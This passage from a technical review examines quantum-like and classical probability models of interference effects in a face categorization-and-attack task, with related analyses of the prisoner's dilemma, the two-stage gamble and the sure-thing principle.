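| Attack rate, told | .40 | .69 | .29 |
| Chance that attacking pays, sorted | .54 | .54 | 0 |
| Chance that attacking pays, told | .30 | .70 | .40 |

When the computer announces the category, the odds change a great deal, and people attack 29 percentage points more often after "bad" than after "good". A participant's own answer does not change the odds, yet people still attack 24 points more often after answering "bad" than after answering "good", so they act on their own guess almost as strongly as on the announced category.

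A Bayesian who understood the task would use the category when the computer revealed it and ignore the label when the participant had chosen it. The Lüders rule, as Wang and Busemeyer apply it, treats the two kinds of trial alike. The observed attack rates are closer to the Lüders prediction but don't match it. Participants attacked type b faces at a rate of .69 after the computer labelled them "bad" and .61 after they had chosen that label themselves. In the third experiment, the two rates were .67 and .66 at the lower reward rate and .81 and .75 at the higher one. Projecting and rescaling alone cannot produce these differences, so a modeller has to attribute them to the later stage in which the participant weighs the actions.

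The sorted rates may also differ because photographs of the same type are not identical. A participant who finds one man sinister may both call him bad and attack him, without either answer causing the other. The 24-point difference therefore combines any effect of naming the category with the effect of such impressions. Told trials avoid this problem because the computer assigns the category at random within each type of face.

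Participants also used face shape when they had no reason to. After the computer announced that a face was bad, they attacked 69% of type b faces and 58% of type g faces, although attacking paid off with probability .70 for both. Neither conditioning with the true odds nor projection alone produces this 11-point difference.

*Comparing Classical and Quantum Probability Accounts of the Interference Effect* (Fisher, Borghetti and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rival model in which people follow ordinary probability but retrieve their memories with some noise. For any parameter values, the model requires certain conditional attack rates to be equal, and the paper reports that earlier data violate this equality. A commenter on the abstract took the equality to be between the told and sorted rates. If that is right, the difference between .69 and .61 is a problem for this model as well as for a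 simple projection.

### Whose weights the totals use

The interference effects for told trials in the earlier table may be less reliable than those for sorted trials, because their totals use the experimenters' 60/40 weights. Those weights did not match how participants sorted the faces in the second experiment, where they called 76% of type b faces bad. The told-trial effects are still consistent in sign. They are positive for type b faces in every group and negative for type g faces in all three groups of the 2016 experiments.

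Using the experimenters' weights, the total attack rate on told trials for type b faces is

.40 × .40 + .60 × .69 = .57

The action-only rate is .60, which gives the published effect of .03. Suppose instead that people on action-only trials silently sort the faces as they do aloud, and then act as they would if the computer had announced the category they chose. Their attack rate should be

.24 × .40 + .76 × .69 = .62

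The gap is now −.02. The same calculation for every group in the second and third experiments gives the following results. The gaps calculated with the 60/40 weights differ from the published ones by up to one percentage point because Wang and Busemeyer averaged over individual participants.

| Face type | Reward rate | Action-only rate | Told total, 60/40 weights | Gap | Told total, participants' weights | Gap |
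|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | .60 | .62 | .57 | .05 | .61 | .01 |
| b | .70 | .60 | .57 | .03 | .62 | −.02 |
| b | .80 | .64 | .61 | .03 | .68 | −.04 |
| g | .60 | .39 | .41 | −.02 | .36 | .03 |
| g | .70 | .37 | .40 | −.03 | .35 | .02 |
| g | .80 | .33 | .40 | −.07 | .31 | .02 |

With the participants' own weights, the gaps shrink to four points or less and average close to zero. The consistent pattern for type b faces disappears, and the one for type g faces changes sign. The positive effects for one type and negative effects for the other therefore come mostly from people sorting faces more decisively than the computer does. They call more type b faces bad than really are, which raises their action-only rate above the told total, and more type g faces good than really are, which lowers it below that total.

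*A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* (2025) says that the critical finding of this line of research is the gap that remains when a computer supplies the category, and presents this gap as a challenge to work built on ordinary probability. However, the trials that challenge ordinary probability are those in which participants chose the category themselves, because the total there is calculated from their own answers.

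In all six rows, the action-only rate also lies between the told rates after "good" and after "bad". For type b faces at the original reward rate, for example, .60 lies between .40 and .69. The told trials alone therefore never show a violation of the law of total probability, because some weighting of the two told rates gives the action-only rate, and people could be using those weights when they aren't told the category.

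In the reweighted table, people on action-only trials attack roughly as often as they would if the computer had announced their own silent guess. Over all sorted trials at the original reward rate, they attack type b faces less often than that, mainly because they attack less after saying "bad" themselves than after the computer says it. Naming the category themselves seems to make people less likely to attack.

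### Other versions of the face task

Later researchers have varied the procedure and the faces. Liu and Townsend (2021), in *Inter-relationship of categorization and decision in a two-stage paradigm*, relaxed the order in which participants dealt with the two questions and measured their response times. The interference effect appeared again. The response times suggested that people work on the category and the action at the same time, and that progress on one speeds up the other.

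Busemeyer and colleagues explained the reversed trials of 2009 by supposing that people always categorize first and then choose an action. If the two processes run in parallel, a model that projects onto a category before weighing the actions describes an artificial case. The quantum-like model can in principle accommodate parallel processing, since it lets beliefs about the category shift during deliberation.

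The original photographs all showed white men with neutral expressions. *The effects of categorization and decision-making of Lorks and Adoks* used faces that varied in skin tone, skin texture, gender and age, while face width and lip thickness remained the only cues to the category. The pattern of results was the same, although the extra variation probably affected how people saw the faces. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on a particular set of photographs, but the effect could still be specific to faces.

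Borghetti, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Generalizability of Diverse Models of Interference Effects* that people bring existing attitudes to faces. They designed a version with non-human stimuli, and a second task in which people divide resources between simple and sophisticated minds, to test whether the effect still appears for one type of stimulus but not the other. In *Integrating Categorization and Decision‐Making*, Zheng, Busemeyer and Nosofsky (2023) also returned to tasks in which people choose a category and then make a decision, because few researchers had studied how categorization and decision-making affect each other.

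*Brainwave Phase Stability* (2022) puts several face experiments on a common scale by calculating the phase angle θ from the measured attack rates. An angle of 90 degrees means no interference. The average is 90.2 degrees for wide faces and 80.9 degrees for narrow ones, with spreads of 1.6 and 4.0 degrees, and the paper treats the angles as stable. However, small effects always give angles near 90 degrees. With attack rates like those in the face task, increasing the gap from .04 to .09 only lowers the angle from about 84 degrees to about 76. The angles can therefore look stable even when the gap varies a lot between studies.

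### The opponent's move in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who learns the opponent's move before choosing is in much the same position as a participant who is told the category. Both learn something that someone else has decided, and this changes what they can expect each choice to earn.

In Shafir and Tversky's study, players defected 84% of the time when told the opponent had cooperated and 97% when told the opponent had defected. By the law of total probability, the defection rate when they were not told should lie between these two rates, whatever they expected the opponent to do. The observed rate was 63%, 21 points below this range. In the face experiments, by contrast, the action-only rates always lay between the two rates measured when participants were told the category.

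Later studies by Croson (1999), Li and Taplin (2002), and Busemeyer and two co-workers (2006) found effects in the same direction.

| Defection rate (%) | Opponent defects | Opponent cooperates | Not known | Points below the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97 | 84 | 63 | 21 |
| Croson | 67 | 32 | 30 | 2 |
| Li and Taplin | 83 | 66 | 60 | 6 |
| Busemeyer and co-workers | 91 | 84 | 66 | 18 |

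In all four experiments, the defection rate was lower when the other player's choice was unknown than when either choice was known. In two of them, it was only a few points below the lower of the two known rates, and a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The experiments support a tendency to cooperate more under uncertainty, but its size depends heavily on the players, the payoffs or the procedure.

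The two largest effects also exceed what the quantum-like model allows if learning the opponent's move is a projection and nothing else changes. Under that assumption, the cooperation rate when players don't know the move can't exceed the sum of the rates when they know the opponent defected and when they know the opponent cooperated. In the 2006 experiment, this limit was 9% + 16% = 25%, but players who didn't know the move cooperated 34% of the time. Croson's and Li and Taplin's results stay within the limit because players who knew the opponent's move cooperated more often in those experiments.

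A player who doesn't know the opponent's move can still hope that both will cooperate, and may feel that cooperating is the right thing to do. Learning the move removes that hope. The face task is less open to such explanations of the gap, because a face belongs to its category whatever the participant does.

### The result of an earlier gamble

Tversky and Shafir's gambling study is the other standard example. They asked students to imagine that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and asked whether they would play it again. 69% accepted after a win, 59% after a loss, and 36% when they did not know the result. These rates violate the law of total probability, which requires the rate for an unknown result to lie between the other two, whatever odds the students had in mind.

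This result has held up less well than the one from the prisoner's dilemma. In 2001 Kühberger and two co-workers repeated the gamble in several experiments and did not find the effect. People who did not know the first result accepted the second gamble about as often as people who had lost the first. An ordinary model can produce that rate if people who don't know the result expect a loss. In 2021 Ziano and colleagues published a close replication with 890 people recruited online, and it did not reproduce the effect either.

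The same replication did reproduce another of Tversky and Shafir's findings. Most students say they would buy a cheap holiday after passing an exam, and most say the same after failing it, but many who don't yet know the result would rather pay a small fee to postpone the decision until they find out. Unlike the gamble, this problem includes an option to wait. People may pay for the delay because they want to know whether the holiday is a reward or a consolation, and a model with only "buy" and "don't buy" leaves out the option to wait.

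The gambles in these studies were imaginary. Barkan and Busemeyer used a version with money at stake, which *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (2025) reanalyses. Their 100 participants had to take a first gamble, then chose between a second gamble and a safe option. They made this choice twice, once as a plan before the first gamble and again after the computer had drawn its result. Because the same person made both choices, the experiment directly measures how much experiencing a result changes a decision, without comparing the averages of different groups. It also distinguishes planning for a result from experiencing it, which the imagined gambles do not.

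## From the updated state to a choice of action

A participant who has just heard or said "bad" is in the state (0, 0, √.5, √.5), which gives attacking a probability of .5. Projection cannot produce any other figure, because rescaling multiplies the two remaining amplitudes by the same number. The probability is also .5 after "good", for both types of face, and on action-only trials, where the modeller does not project. Yet in Wang and Busemeyer's second experiment, participants attacked 69% of the type b faces the computer had called bad and 28% of the type g faces it had called good.

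The model also needs a deliberation stage, in which the participant weighs the payoffs and the state turns towards attacking or withdrawing. The update only determines where deliberation starts. Busemeyer and colleagues point out that the even split between the two actions implies that a person with no time to deliberate would choose at random.

### The two-state fit

The two-state model has no separate deliberation stage, because the angle between its category axes and its action axes takes the place of the payoffs. Busemeyer and colleagues fitted this model to their 2009 data, averaging the sorted trials with the reversed ones.

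Their fit to type b faces nearly matches the earlier worked example. With cos θ set to .333, the model reproduces the action-only attack rate of .69 and misses the rates after "good" and "bad" by .03 each.

The model fails on type g faces because it requires the attack rates after "good" and "bad" categorizations to add up to one, and the observed rates were .36 and .53. Splitting the error evenly between them gives .415 and .585. Since students called 82% of these faces good, they would then attack .82 × .415 + .18 × .585 = 45% of them on sorted trials, compared with 39% in the data. The action-only rate was also 39%, so the model would need a negative cross term even though these faces showed no interference effect.

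### The belief-action entanglement model

The belief-action entanglement model replaced it. This model uses four basis states, each of which combines a category with an action. The 2016 version has four steps.

1. **Starting state.** If a participant would call a type b face bad with probability p, the two "good" amplitudes are each √((1 − p)/2) and the two "bad" amplitudes are each √(p/2). For p = .80 this is the familiar (√.1, √.1, √.4, √.4). For a type g face, the "good" and "bad" amplitudes change places.
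2. **Projection.** On sorted and told trials, the modeller projects the state onto the named category and rescales it. On action-only trials, the state stays as it is.
3. **Deliberation.** The modeller multiplies the state by the matrix U = exp(−i(π/2)(H1 + H2)).
4. **Choice.** By the Born rule, the probability of attacking is the squared size of the good-attack amplitude plus that of the bad-attack amplitude.

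The matrices H1 and H2 determine how each amplitude affects the others over time. H1 represents the payoffs, and H2 represents a tendency for beliefs and actions to become consistent. The exponential of a matrix A is the sum 1 + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which gives the combined result of many tiny successive changes. The number π/2 is the deliberation time, and the factor i makes the amplitudes complex while keeping the state at length one.

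### How the payoffs turn the state

Each category has a utility μ, which is positive if the participant is inclined to attack faces in that category and negative if not. The modeller multiplies μ by the reward rate R. Writing x for Rμ, the part of H1 that applies to bad faces is:

| | From bad-attack | From bad-withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| To bad-attack | x/√(1 + x²) | 1/√(1 + x²) |
| To bad-withdraw | 1/√(1 + x²) | −x/√(1 + x²) |

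The part for good faces has the same form, with its own μ. All the entries linking "good" to "bad" are zero, so H1 changes what the participant is inclined to do but not what they believe about the face.

On told trials, Wang and Busemeyer let only H1 act. Multiplying any state by H1 twice gives back the original state, which reduces the exponential to U = −iH1. The factor −i turns every amplitude by the same angle and so affects no probability. Multiplying (√.5, √.5) by the table above gives a bad-attack amplitude of size (1 + x)/√(2(1 + x²)), and squaring it gives

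p(attack | bad) = ½ + Rμ/(1 + (Rμ)²)

For type b faces, the fitted utility μ for the bad category is .314. With R = .7, Rμ is .22 and the formula gives an attack probability of .50 + .21 = .71, compared with the observed .69. The fitted utility for the good category is −.124, which gives .41, compared with the observed .40. Attacking would be certain at Rμ = 1, and withdrawing would be certain at Rμ = −1.

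The choice of π/2 as the deliberation time also affects the prediction. For a deliberation time t, the last part of the formula is multiplied by sin² t, so the probability of attacking rises from .50 at the start to .71 at t = π/2, then falls back to .50 at t = π. Busemeyer and colleagues equate π/2 with about two seconds. Taken literally, this means that a participant who thought for about four seconds would attack half the time, as if they had never considered the payoffs. Busemeyer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people decide before the first peak, and they set t to π/2 in all their calculations.

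*More Causes Less Effect* makes the general point that a state evolving in this way swings between "yes" and "no" forever. It suggests using the Lindblad equation, which physicists apply to systems that interact with their surroundings, to let an opinion settle. A Markov model avoids this problem because its probability of attacking climbs towards a fixed level and stays there.

### How beliefs and actions affect each other

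H1 alone produces no cross term, because it keeps the "good" and "bad" parts of the state separate. Busemeyer and colleagues therefore added H2, citing Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people tend to change their beliefs to fit their actions.

H2 connects good-attack with bad-attack, and good-withdraw with bad-withdraw. The number γ sets its strength. If γ is 1 and H1 is zero, deliberation changes the starting state as follows:

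| Probability | Good-attack | Good-withdraw | Bad-attack | Bad-withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | .10 | .10 | .40 | .40 |
| After | .05 | .45 | .45 | .05 |

Before deliberation, each amplitude is the product of an amplitude for the category and an amplitude for the action, but afterwards the amplitudes no longer factor this way. "Bad" and "attack" each have a probability of .5, so multiplying them would give bad-attack a probability of .25 instead of .45. Physicists call a state that does not factor this way entangled, hence the model's name.

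H2 alone leaves the probability of attacking at .5 because it never moves amplitude between attacking and withdrawing. Interference requires both matrices. When both are present, amplitude can pass from good-withdraw to good-attack through H1 and then to bad-attack through H2, where it adds to amplitude that started in the "bad" plane.

Interference also requires the utilities for good and bad to differ in magnitude. Suppose the payoffs favour attacking bad faces exactly as strongly as they favour withdrawing from good ones, so that the utility for bad is minus the utility for good. Swapping "good" with "bad" and "attack" with "withdraw" then leaves both matrices unchanged, so the cross terms for attacking and withdrawing are equal. They must also sum to zero, because the participant always either attacks or withdraws, so both are zero.

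Wang and Busemeyer use this property to explain why the interference effect appears for type b faces but not type g faces. They use the same γ for both types, but allow unequal utilities for type b faces (.314 and −.124) and constrain the utilities for type g faces to be equal and opposite (.273 and −.273).

### Sorted and told trials

Saying "bad" and hearing it lead to the same projected state, so the model can produce different attack rates for the two kinds of trial only through deliberation. Wang and Busemeyer switch H2 off on told trials, arguing that the computer has settled the category and the participant's belief cannot drift. They leave it on for sorted trials because the participant's own answer may be wrong.

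For type b faces with the fitted γ of .85, this lowers the predicted attack rate after "bad" from .71 on told trials to .68 on sorted trials, and after "good" from .41 to .33. The observed rates fell from .69 to .61 and from .40 to .37. The model correctly predicts both drops, but it predicts a larger drop after "good", whereas the larger observed drop was after "bad".

The model also has consequences for belief that the attack rates do not show. Its full prediction for a type b face that the participant has just called bad is:

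| | Good-attack | Good-withdraw | Bad-attack | Bad-withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the projection | 0 | 0 | .50 | .50 |
| After deliberation | .24 | .23 | .45 | .09 |

The model predicts that a participant who says "bad" would, if asked again a few seconds later, say "good" with probability .47. The chance of switching from "good" to "bad" is also .47. It is hard to believe that people change their minds this often about a face that is still on the screen. A second category question at the end of each sorted trial would test the prediction.

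*Towards a new quantum cognition model* (2016) raises the opposite objection, that the model makes people too certain just after their first answer, before H2 has had time to act. Projection makes a person who has said "good" certain that the face is good, so they should put the probability at 1 if asked for a judgement and always repeat their answer if asked again. The paper suggests that people would instead remain uncertain and sometimes change their answer. The model's two predictions describe someone who is first completely sure and then almost completely unsure, when moderate confidence throughout seems more likely.

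In the fitted model, H2 also produces much less consistency between belief and action than its purpose suggests. On action-only trials with type b faces, 58% of those who attack end up believing the face is bad, compared with 47% of those who withdraw. In the 2009 study, students who chose an action before naming the category answered "bad" for 85% of the type b faces they had attacked and 72% of those they had withdrawn from. The comparison is rough because the fitted values come from different students. It would also not count against the model if people on those trials mentally categorize the face before acting, as the 2009 researchers believe.

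### The Markov model it competed with

Wang and Busemeyer compared their model with a Markov model that has the same four basis states and sequence of steps. Its starting state is a list of probabilities, the update is ordinary conditioning, and a transition matrix replaces U. After either category is revealed, the participant starts evenly split between attacking and withdrawing, then moves back and forth between them.

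For a bad face, the rate of moving towards attacking is k × R/(1 − R) times the rate of moving towards withdrawing, where k is a fitted number. For type b faces k is .845, so the ratio at R = .7 is 1.97. If deliberation went on forever, the probability of attacking would settle at 1.97/2.97 = .663. By the end of the model's deliberation time it has reached .655, which the researchers report as .66. For a good face the fraction becomes (1 − R)/R, and a k of 1.29 leads to a probability of attacking of .39.

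Both models have five free parameters, including the probability of assigning a face to its more likely category. The Markov model adds four values of k, one for each combination of face type and category. The quantum-like model adds γ and three utilities, two for type b faces and one for type g faces.

The Markov model gives the same predictions for sorted and told trials, since both begin in the same state and go through the same deliberation. Adding a consistency process like H2 to the Markov model produced no interference and made the fit worse.

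### Fitting the second experiment

The researchers chose the values of the five numbers that came closest to twelve observed rates from the second experiment.

| | Observed | Markov | Quantum-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type b** | | | |
| Called bad | .76 | .77 | .79 |
| Attack after "good", sorted | .37 | .39 | .33 |
| Attack after "bad", sorted | .61 | .66 | .68 |
| Attack after "good", told | .40 | .39 | .41 |
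| Attack after "bad", told | .69 | .66 | .71 |
| Attack, action-only | .60 | .59 | .63 |
| **Type g** | | | |
| Called bad | .22 | .23 | .21 |
| Attack after "good", sorted | .33 | .31 | .33 |
| Attack after "bad", sorted | .53 | .56 | .67 |
| Attack after "good", told | .28 | .31 | .32 |
| Attack after "bad", told | .58 | .56 | .68 |
| Attack, action-only | .37 | .37 | .40 |

The root-mean-square error, calculated from the twelve differences, was .024 for the Markov model and .061 for the quantum-like model.

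About 70% of the quantum-like model's total squared error comes from two rates for attacking type g faces after "bad". The model predicts .67 and .68, but participants attacked at rates of .53 and .58. These errors arise because the model forces the type g utilities to be equal and opposite, which makes the attack rates after "good" and "bad" add up to one. The same constraint made the two-state model fail on type g faces, and the larger model reintroduces it to remove the interference effect.

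The quantum-like model does better on the comparison the researchers built it for. For type b faces, it predicts an action-only rate about .02 to .03 above the rate on sorted trials, and the observed gap was .04. The Markov model predicts no gap.

### Predicting new reward rates

A model can fit one set of data well because it is flexible, so Wang and Busemeyer added a harder test. They kept the five numbers from the second experiment and used them to predict 24 rates from the third, which had reward rates of .60 and .80. The overall error was .068 for the Markov model and .058 for the quantum-like one, and they concluded that the quantum-like model predicts better.

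The two groups give opposite results when their errors are calculated separately from the published predictions:

| Error | Second experiment (.70, fitted) | Third experiment (.60) | Third experiment (.80) | Third experiment, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | .024 | .087 | .034 | .068 |
| Quantum-like | .061 | .044 | .066 | .058 |

The quantum-like model does much better than the Markov model at a reward rate of .60 and worse, by a smaller margin, at .80. This is mainly because the two models use the reward rate differently. In the Markov model, the factor R/(1 − R) grows from 1.5 at .60 to 4 at .80, so the model predicts a large change in behaviour. In the quantum-like model, Rμ grows by only a third.

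| Attack rate, type b, told "bad" | .60 | .70 | .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | .67 | .69 | .81 |
| Markov | .55 | .66 | .77 |
| Quantum-like | .68 | .71 | .74 |

Participants behaved almost the same at .60 and .70, perhaps because the instructions described the odds only in words, but they were more decisive at .80. The quantum-like model's predictions change little with the odds, so they match the first two rates but not the third.

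Neither model's use of the reward rate R follows from its probability rules. A Markov model's rates could depend more weakly on R, or a quantum-like model's utilities could depend on it more strongly. The test therefore compares two guesses about payoffs as much as it compares ordinary with quantum probability. Both guesses also give odd results at a reward rate of .50, where knowing a face's category would not help people choose the rewarded action. After people hear the category of a type b face, the quantum-like model predicts that they would attack 65% of bad faces and 44% of good ones, while the Markov model predicts 46% and 56%.

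The quantum-like model also mispredicted the interference effect at the .80 reward rate. It predicted a gap of .02 between sorted and action-only trials for type b faces, almost the same as at .70, but the observed gap was about zero. Greater certainty about the payoffs might well remove the effect, but nothing in the model makes it fade as R increases.

When the researchers fitted the Markov and quantum-like models to all 36 rates from the three reward conditions at once, each model accounted for 98% of the variation. The Markov model came closer to the attack rates after each category, and the quantum-like model came closer to the interference effects.

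Results elsewhere also depend on the task. In *Comparing Markov and quantum random walk models of categorization decisions*, Epping and Busemeyer (2021) had people learn categories of simple visual stimuli and then rate how likely a stimulus was to belong to each category. A quantum-like model clearly outperformed the matching Markov model when the categories had no rule that people could put into words. The difference was smaller when a simple rule defined the categories. The researchers had expected this because they thought people read a rule-based answer off a definite state but construct an answer as they respond when there is no such rule.

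### Assumptions added to fit the data

Several parts of the belief-action entanglement model come from the researchers' choices rather than from the rules of quantum probability. The 2009 version accounted for the difference between the two types of face by setting γ to zero for type g faces and .96 for type b faces. It matched the type g rates exactly and came close for type b, predicting an action-only attack rate of .74 when the students' actual rate was .69. But it used three adjustable parameters to fit four rates for each type of face, which Busemeyer and colleagues called "not very impressive". They had no explanation for why the two types should differ. The fitted utility for good type b faces also had the wrong sign, so the payoffs encouraged attacking even those faces.

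The 2016 version uses the same γ for both types of face but gives them different utilities. Wang and Busemeyer cite research on stereotypes to support their assumption that attacking feels more justified when a face looks bad. The assumption is plausible, but it does not explain why the utilities for type g faces should be exactly equal and opposite. Wang and Busemeyer imposed that condition so that the model would reproduce the pattern they had already seen.

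Switching γ off on told trials is another such choice. If H2 stayed on, the model would predict the same attack rates for told trials as for sorted ones. For type b faces after "good", it would predict .33 instead of .41, and the observed rate was .40. The switch is psychologically reasonable, but it means the model accounts for the difference between saying "bad" and hearing it by changing the deliberation process between the two kinds of trial. A Markov model allowed a similar change could also predict different rates for them.

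*An evidential dynamical model to predict the interference effect* objects that the degree of entanglement is artificially defined. The objection has some force, because the researchers estimate γ from choices and have no separate measure of how strongly a person wants beliefs and actions to agree. In the model's favour, γ has the same sign in their models of the face task, the prisoner's dilemma and the two-stage gamble. In all three, beliefs move towards agreement with the intended action.

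Fisher, Houpt and colleagues, in *A comparison of quantum and multinomial processing tree models*, measured how much the model's constraints matter. The experiment yields four interference effects, one for each type of face on each type of trial (sorted or told). Each can be positive, negative or absent, so there are 81 possible patterns. The researchers searched the range of possible parameter values and counted an effect as absent if it was no larger than .01. With equal and opposite utilities for type g faces, the model can produce only 27 patterns, because this condition rules out an effect for those faces on sorted trials. The modellers added the condition to match their data, and without it the model can produce all 81. The rules of quantum probability and the matrices H1 and H2 therefore exclude no patterns by themselves.

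## Explanations within ordinary probability

People's attack rate on type b faces is about .035 lower when they first name the category themselves than when they only choose an action. Their attack rate on type g faces hardly changes. The belief-action entanglement model explains the gap as interference between amplitudes. Other researchers have tried to explain it, or the similar gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and the two-stage gamble, with ordinary probability and different assumptions about how people decide.

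### Signal detection

In signal detection theory, the modeller represents the participant's impression of each face, such as how narrow it looks, as a point in a space. One boundary in that space separates the impressions the participant calls bad from those they call good, and another separates the impressions that lead them to attack from those that lead them to withdraw.

If the attack boundary stays in the same place, sorting cannot change how often the participant attacks, because on both kinds of trial they attack exactly the faces that fall on the attack side. Wang and Busemeyer point out that this holds for any number of dimensions, any distribution of impressions and any shape of boundary.

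The attack region would have to shrink on sorted trials to produce the gap, but that should reduce attacks on both types of face. If the impressions of each type follow bell curves of equal width, a shift that lowers the attack rate on type b faces from .60 to .565 also lowers the rate on type g faces from .39 to about .356. That drop of .034 is much larger than the observed drop of .008, whose confidence interval ends at .023.

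Wang and Busemeyer add that people who move the boundary further should show larger gaps for both types of face, so the two gaps should correlate positively. The correlation was −.16 in their first experiment. This is weaker evidence than the averages because most of the variation in individual gaps is noise, which would hide all but a very strong correlation.

Told trials also need shifts to match the observed attack rates: the attack region for type b faces must grow when the computer announces "bad" and shrink when it announces "good". Wang and Busemeyer call such shifts arbitrary, arguing that the announcement should change which faces are likely but not the boundary. This objection is less convincing for told trials than for sorted trials, because signal detection theorists routinely move a boundary when the payoffs change, and the announcement changes the odds that attacking will be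 rewarded. On sorted trials those odds stay the same, so there is no such reason for a shift.

The face task also causes a more basic problem because face width and lip thickness always varied together, so the faces differ along essentially one dimension. A participant with one fixed cutoff for calling a face bad and another for attacking it would never attack a face they had called good if the attack cutoff were stricter, and would never withdraw from a face they had called bad if it were looser. In the second experiment, participants attacked 37% of the type b faces they called good and withdrew from 39% of those they called bad. Cutoffs that vary from one judgement to the next would remove the problem, but Wang and Busemeyer saw no clear way to build a complete model and did not fit one.

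### Hidden states in a Markov model

Adding hidden states to a Markov model is not enough, because Wang and Busemeyer's proof covers any number of hidden states. The model would also have to assume that sorting changes how people deliberate.

Perhaps having to sort the faces makes people pay more attention to the category. Wang and Busemeyer reply that more attention should make people choose the likelier category more often. Participants would then call more type b faces bad and attack more of them on sorted trials, which is the opposite of the observed effect.

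A different change to deliberation fits better, in which people become .045 less likely to attack a face after calling it bad themselves, whatever its type. They call about 78% of type b faces and 22% of type g faces bad, so sorting would lower the overall attack rates for the two types by about .035 and .010. The observed gaps are .035 and .008. One extra number thus accounts for both the gap for type b faces and its near absence for type g faces. But that number was chosen to fit the data, and it wrongly predicts a gap of about .03 for type b faces at the .80 reward rate, where the observed gap was close to zero. The quantum-like model's prediction there was also too high.

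For the prisoner's dilemma, Nasu and Maruyama describe two earlier attempts to extend ordinary models. In 2022, Xin and colleagues built a Markov model that accounts for a player's uncertainty about the opponent's move. Moreira and Wichert added hidden variables to a Bayesian network, which links events through ordinary conditional probabilities. The network could reproduce the data, but its hidden part grew increasingly complex, and no single simple network covered both the known and unknown conditions. Moreira and Wichert turned to a quantum-like network instead.

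### Revising the category before acting

At the 2022 International Conference on Cognitive Modelling, Fisher and colleagues presented the Judgment Revision model, a three-step multinomial processing tree for the face task. Each branch of such a tree is a mental step with its own probability, and the probability of a response is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it.

1. The participant sorts the face, choosing its more likely category with probability j.
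2. With probability c, the participant is certain and keeps this judgement. Otherwise they switch to the other category.
3. The participant attacks with a probability that depends on the type of face and the category they now have in mind.

On told trials, only the last step applies. On action-only trials, participants go through all three steps silently. If c is always the same, they attack equally often on sorted and action-only trials. The model produces a gap only if people are more certain after one particular answer, which is calling a type b face good. With c′ for this higher certainty, the gap for type b faces is

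(1 − j)(c′ − c)(a_B − a_G)

where a_B and a_G are the probabilities of attacking a type b face that the participant takes to be bad or good.

The second experiment allows a rough check. The estimates from told trials are .69 for a_B and .40 for a_G. Participants attacked 61% of the type b faces they called bad, and solving .69c + .40(1 − c) = .61 gives c = .72. The same calculation for type g faces gives .83 after either answer. A single value of about .8 would therefore fit three of the four combinations of face and answer reasonably well.

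The exception is the one the model has a special parameter for. Participants attacked 37% of the type b faces they called good and 40% of those the computer called good. Even with complete certainty, the model cannot predict a rate below .40. With c′ set to 1, it predicts a gap of .24 × .28 × .29, or about .02, half the observed .04.

Fisher and colleagues justify assuming higher certainty by pointing out that .37 is closer to zero than .40, so they base the assumption on the data it is meant to explain. If people were more certain because they call a narrow face good only when it looks unusually friendly, they should also be more certain after calling a type g face bad, but their certainty there is no higher than after "good".

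If c is .72 and c′ is 1, the tree predicts that 28% of people who call a type b face bad change their minds before acting, and that nobody who calls it good does. A second category question would therefore also distinguish the tree from the belief-action entanglement model, which predicts equal switching after both answers.

Fisher and colleagues found that their tree and the quantum-like model fitted the data about equally well, so they compared how flexible the two models were. They counted how many of the 81 interference patterns each model could generate and calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, for each. The coefficient is zero if every pattern takes up an equal share of the parameter values and one if a single pattern takes up all of them, so a higher number means a less flexible model.

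| Model | Patterns | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum-like, type g utilities equal and opposite | 27 | .868 |
| Quantum-like, all utilities free | 81 | .656 |
| Tree, one level of certainty | 9 | .910 |
| Tree, extra certainty for type b faces called good | 27 | .791 |

The tree with one level of certainty is the least flexible model but cannot produce the observed gap. The tree with extra certainty and the constrained quantum-like model can produce the same 27 patterns, but the quantum-like model concentrates more of its parameter values on a few of them. This concentration favours the quantum-like model, although the search treated all parameter values as equally plausible.

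The quantum-like model also has fewer adjustable numbers than the tree, five instead of seven. The tree has a separate number for each attack probability and does not include the reward rate, so it cannot predict what people do when the reward rate changes.

### Being told and being true

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, argue that experiments in which people learn an outcome do not test the law. They imagine that half the people facing the two-stage gamble would take the second bet only if told they had won the first, and the other half only if told they had lost. The acceptance rates are then 50% after a win, 50% after a loss and 0% when the result is unknown, yet each person's preferences are coherent.

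The usual argument equates the probability of betting given that the first bet was won with the probability of betting after being told that it was won. Telling people the result is an intervention by the experimenter, so there are two probability distributions, one for people who hear the result and one for people who don't. The law of total probability holds within each distribution but does not connect the two.

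The same point applies to told trials in the face task. On action-only trials, the computer has already assigned each face to a category, but participants cannot see it, so they attack bad and good type b faces at the same rate, .60. The law of total probability then gives .60 × .60 + .40 × .60 = .60, and no experimental result could have violated it.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens propose testing the sure-thing principle instead. Under this rule, formulated by the statistician Leonard Savage, a person who would choose an action whatever the outcome of an event should also choose it without knowing the outcome. Suppose 90% of people would accept the second bet after a win and 80% after a loss. Then at most 10% + 20% = 30% would refuse in at least one case, so at least 70% would accept in both. If everyone follows the principle, at least 70% must also accept when they don't know the result.

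In general, if x and y are the rates of an action in the two known cases, the rate u in the unknown case must satisfy

x + y − 1 ≤ u ≤ x + y

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call this the disjunction law. They also prove the converse, that any three rates within these limits could come from a group in which everyone follows the principle.

When different students answered each question in the gambling study, 69% accepted after a win, 57% after a loss and 38% without knowing the outcome. Given the first two rates, the sure-thing principle requires at least 26% to accept without knowing, so these results do not show that anyone broke it. In another version, 98 students each answered all three questions, and their individual answers show that 30 of them broke the principle. In Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemma, 97% defected when they knew the opponent had made one move and 84% when they knew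 the opponent had made the other. The principle therefore requires at least 81% to defect when the move is unknown, but only 63% did. Sampling error aside, some of those players must have broken the principle.

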